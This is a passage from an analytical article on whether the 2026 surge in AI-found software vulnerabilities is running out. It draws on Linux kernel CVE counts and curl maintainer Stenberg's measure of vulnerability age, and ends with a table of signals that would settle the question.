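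The dated records are mostly useful for the Linux kernel, where the age of most bugs is known. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release rose from around 500 to nearly 2,000. Many were low-priority flaws in old or obscure drivers, the parts of the kernel that control particular devices. We would expect this if AI has reached code that few people had ever examined. The increase may not be a good guide to the parts of the kernel that everybody uses.

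A successful clean-up would also begin with a wave of old bugs. Suppose developers add 100 findable bugs to a project each year, and finders catch all of them within the year. They also find 400 old bugs in the first year, then 200, 100 and 50 in the next three. The share of finds that are old bugs then falls from 80% in the first year to 67%, 50% and 33%. We can therefore infer from the high numbers of old bugs found in 2026 that the clean-up is not finished, but not how long it will take.

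Stenberg proposed judging progress by how old vulnerabilities are when they are found. If tools could find almost everything, they would soon have only recent mistakes left to report. As of April 2026, neither the age of curl's vulnerabilities nor its number of bug fixes had begun to fall, though Stenberg stressed that one project is weak evidence.

Stenberg's age curve changes slowly because it averages all of curl's past vulnerabilities. If a project had 200 past vulnerabilities with an average age of seven years, adding 20 brand new ones would only lower the average to 6.4 years. The median age of the vulnerabilities found each quarter would show a change much sooner.

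### What would settle the question?

The following observations would help show whether a surge is running out or will continue. They are most informative for a fixed group of programs, because totals for all software also depend on how many new programs people search.

| What to measure | If the surge is running out | If it will continue |
|---|---|---|
| Median age of each quarter's new finds | Falls towards a few months | Stays at several years |
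| Repeat search with the same model and budget | Finds almost nothing new | Still finds many new flaws |
| First search with a new model | Finds little that earlier models missed | Starts with another large burst |
| Overlap between different models' finds | High and rising | Low |
| Severe flaws found per dollar | Falls faster than searching gets cheaper | Holds steady or rises |

The first search with a new model is the most important of these for a forecast beyond the next year, because a repeat search with an old model will almost certainly find less whichever view is right. The case for a lasting decline would be much stronger if two or three successive models each found little in programs their predecessors had searched.

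Counting reports could give the wrong answer. Curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest, so a chart of its reports would have shown the surge ending that month. Stenberg is also on the security teams of other projects that stayed open, and their reports hardly slowed. Other projects that can't keep up may close their programmes or raise their standards, so accepted reports could fall because there are too many flaws to handle.
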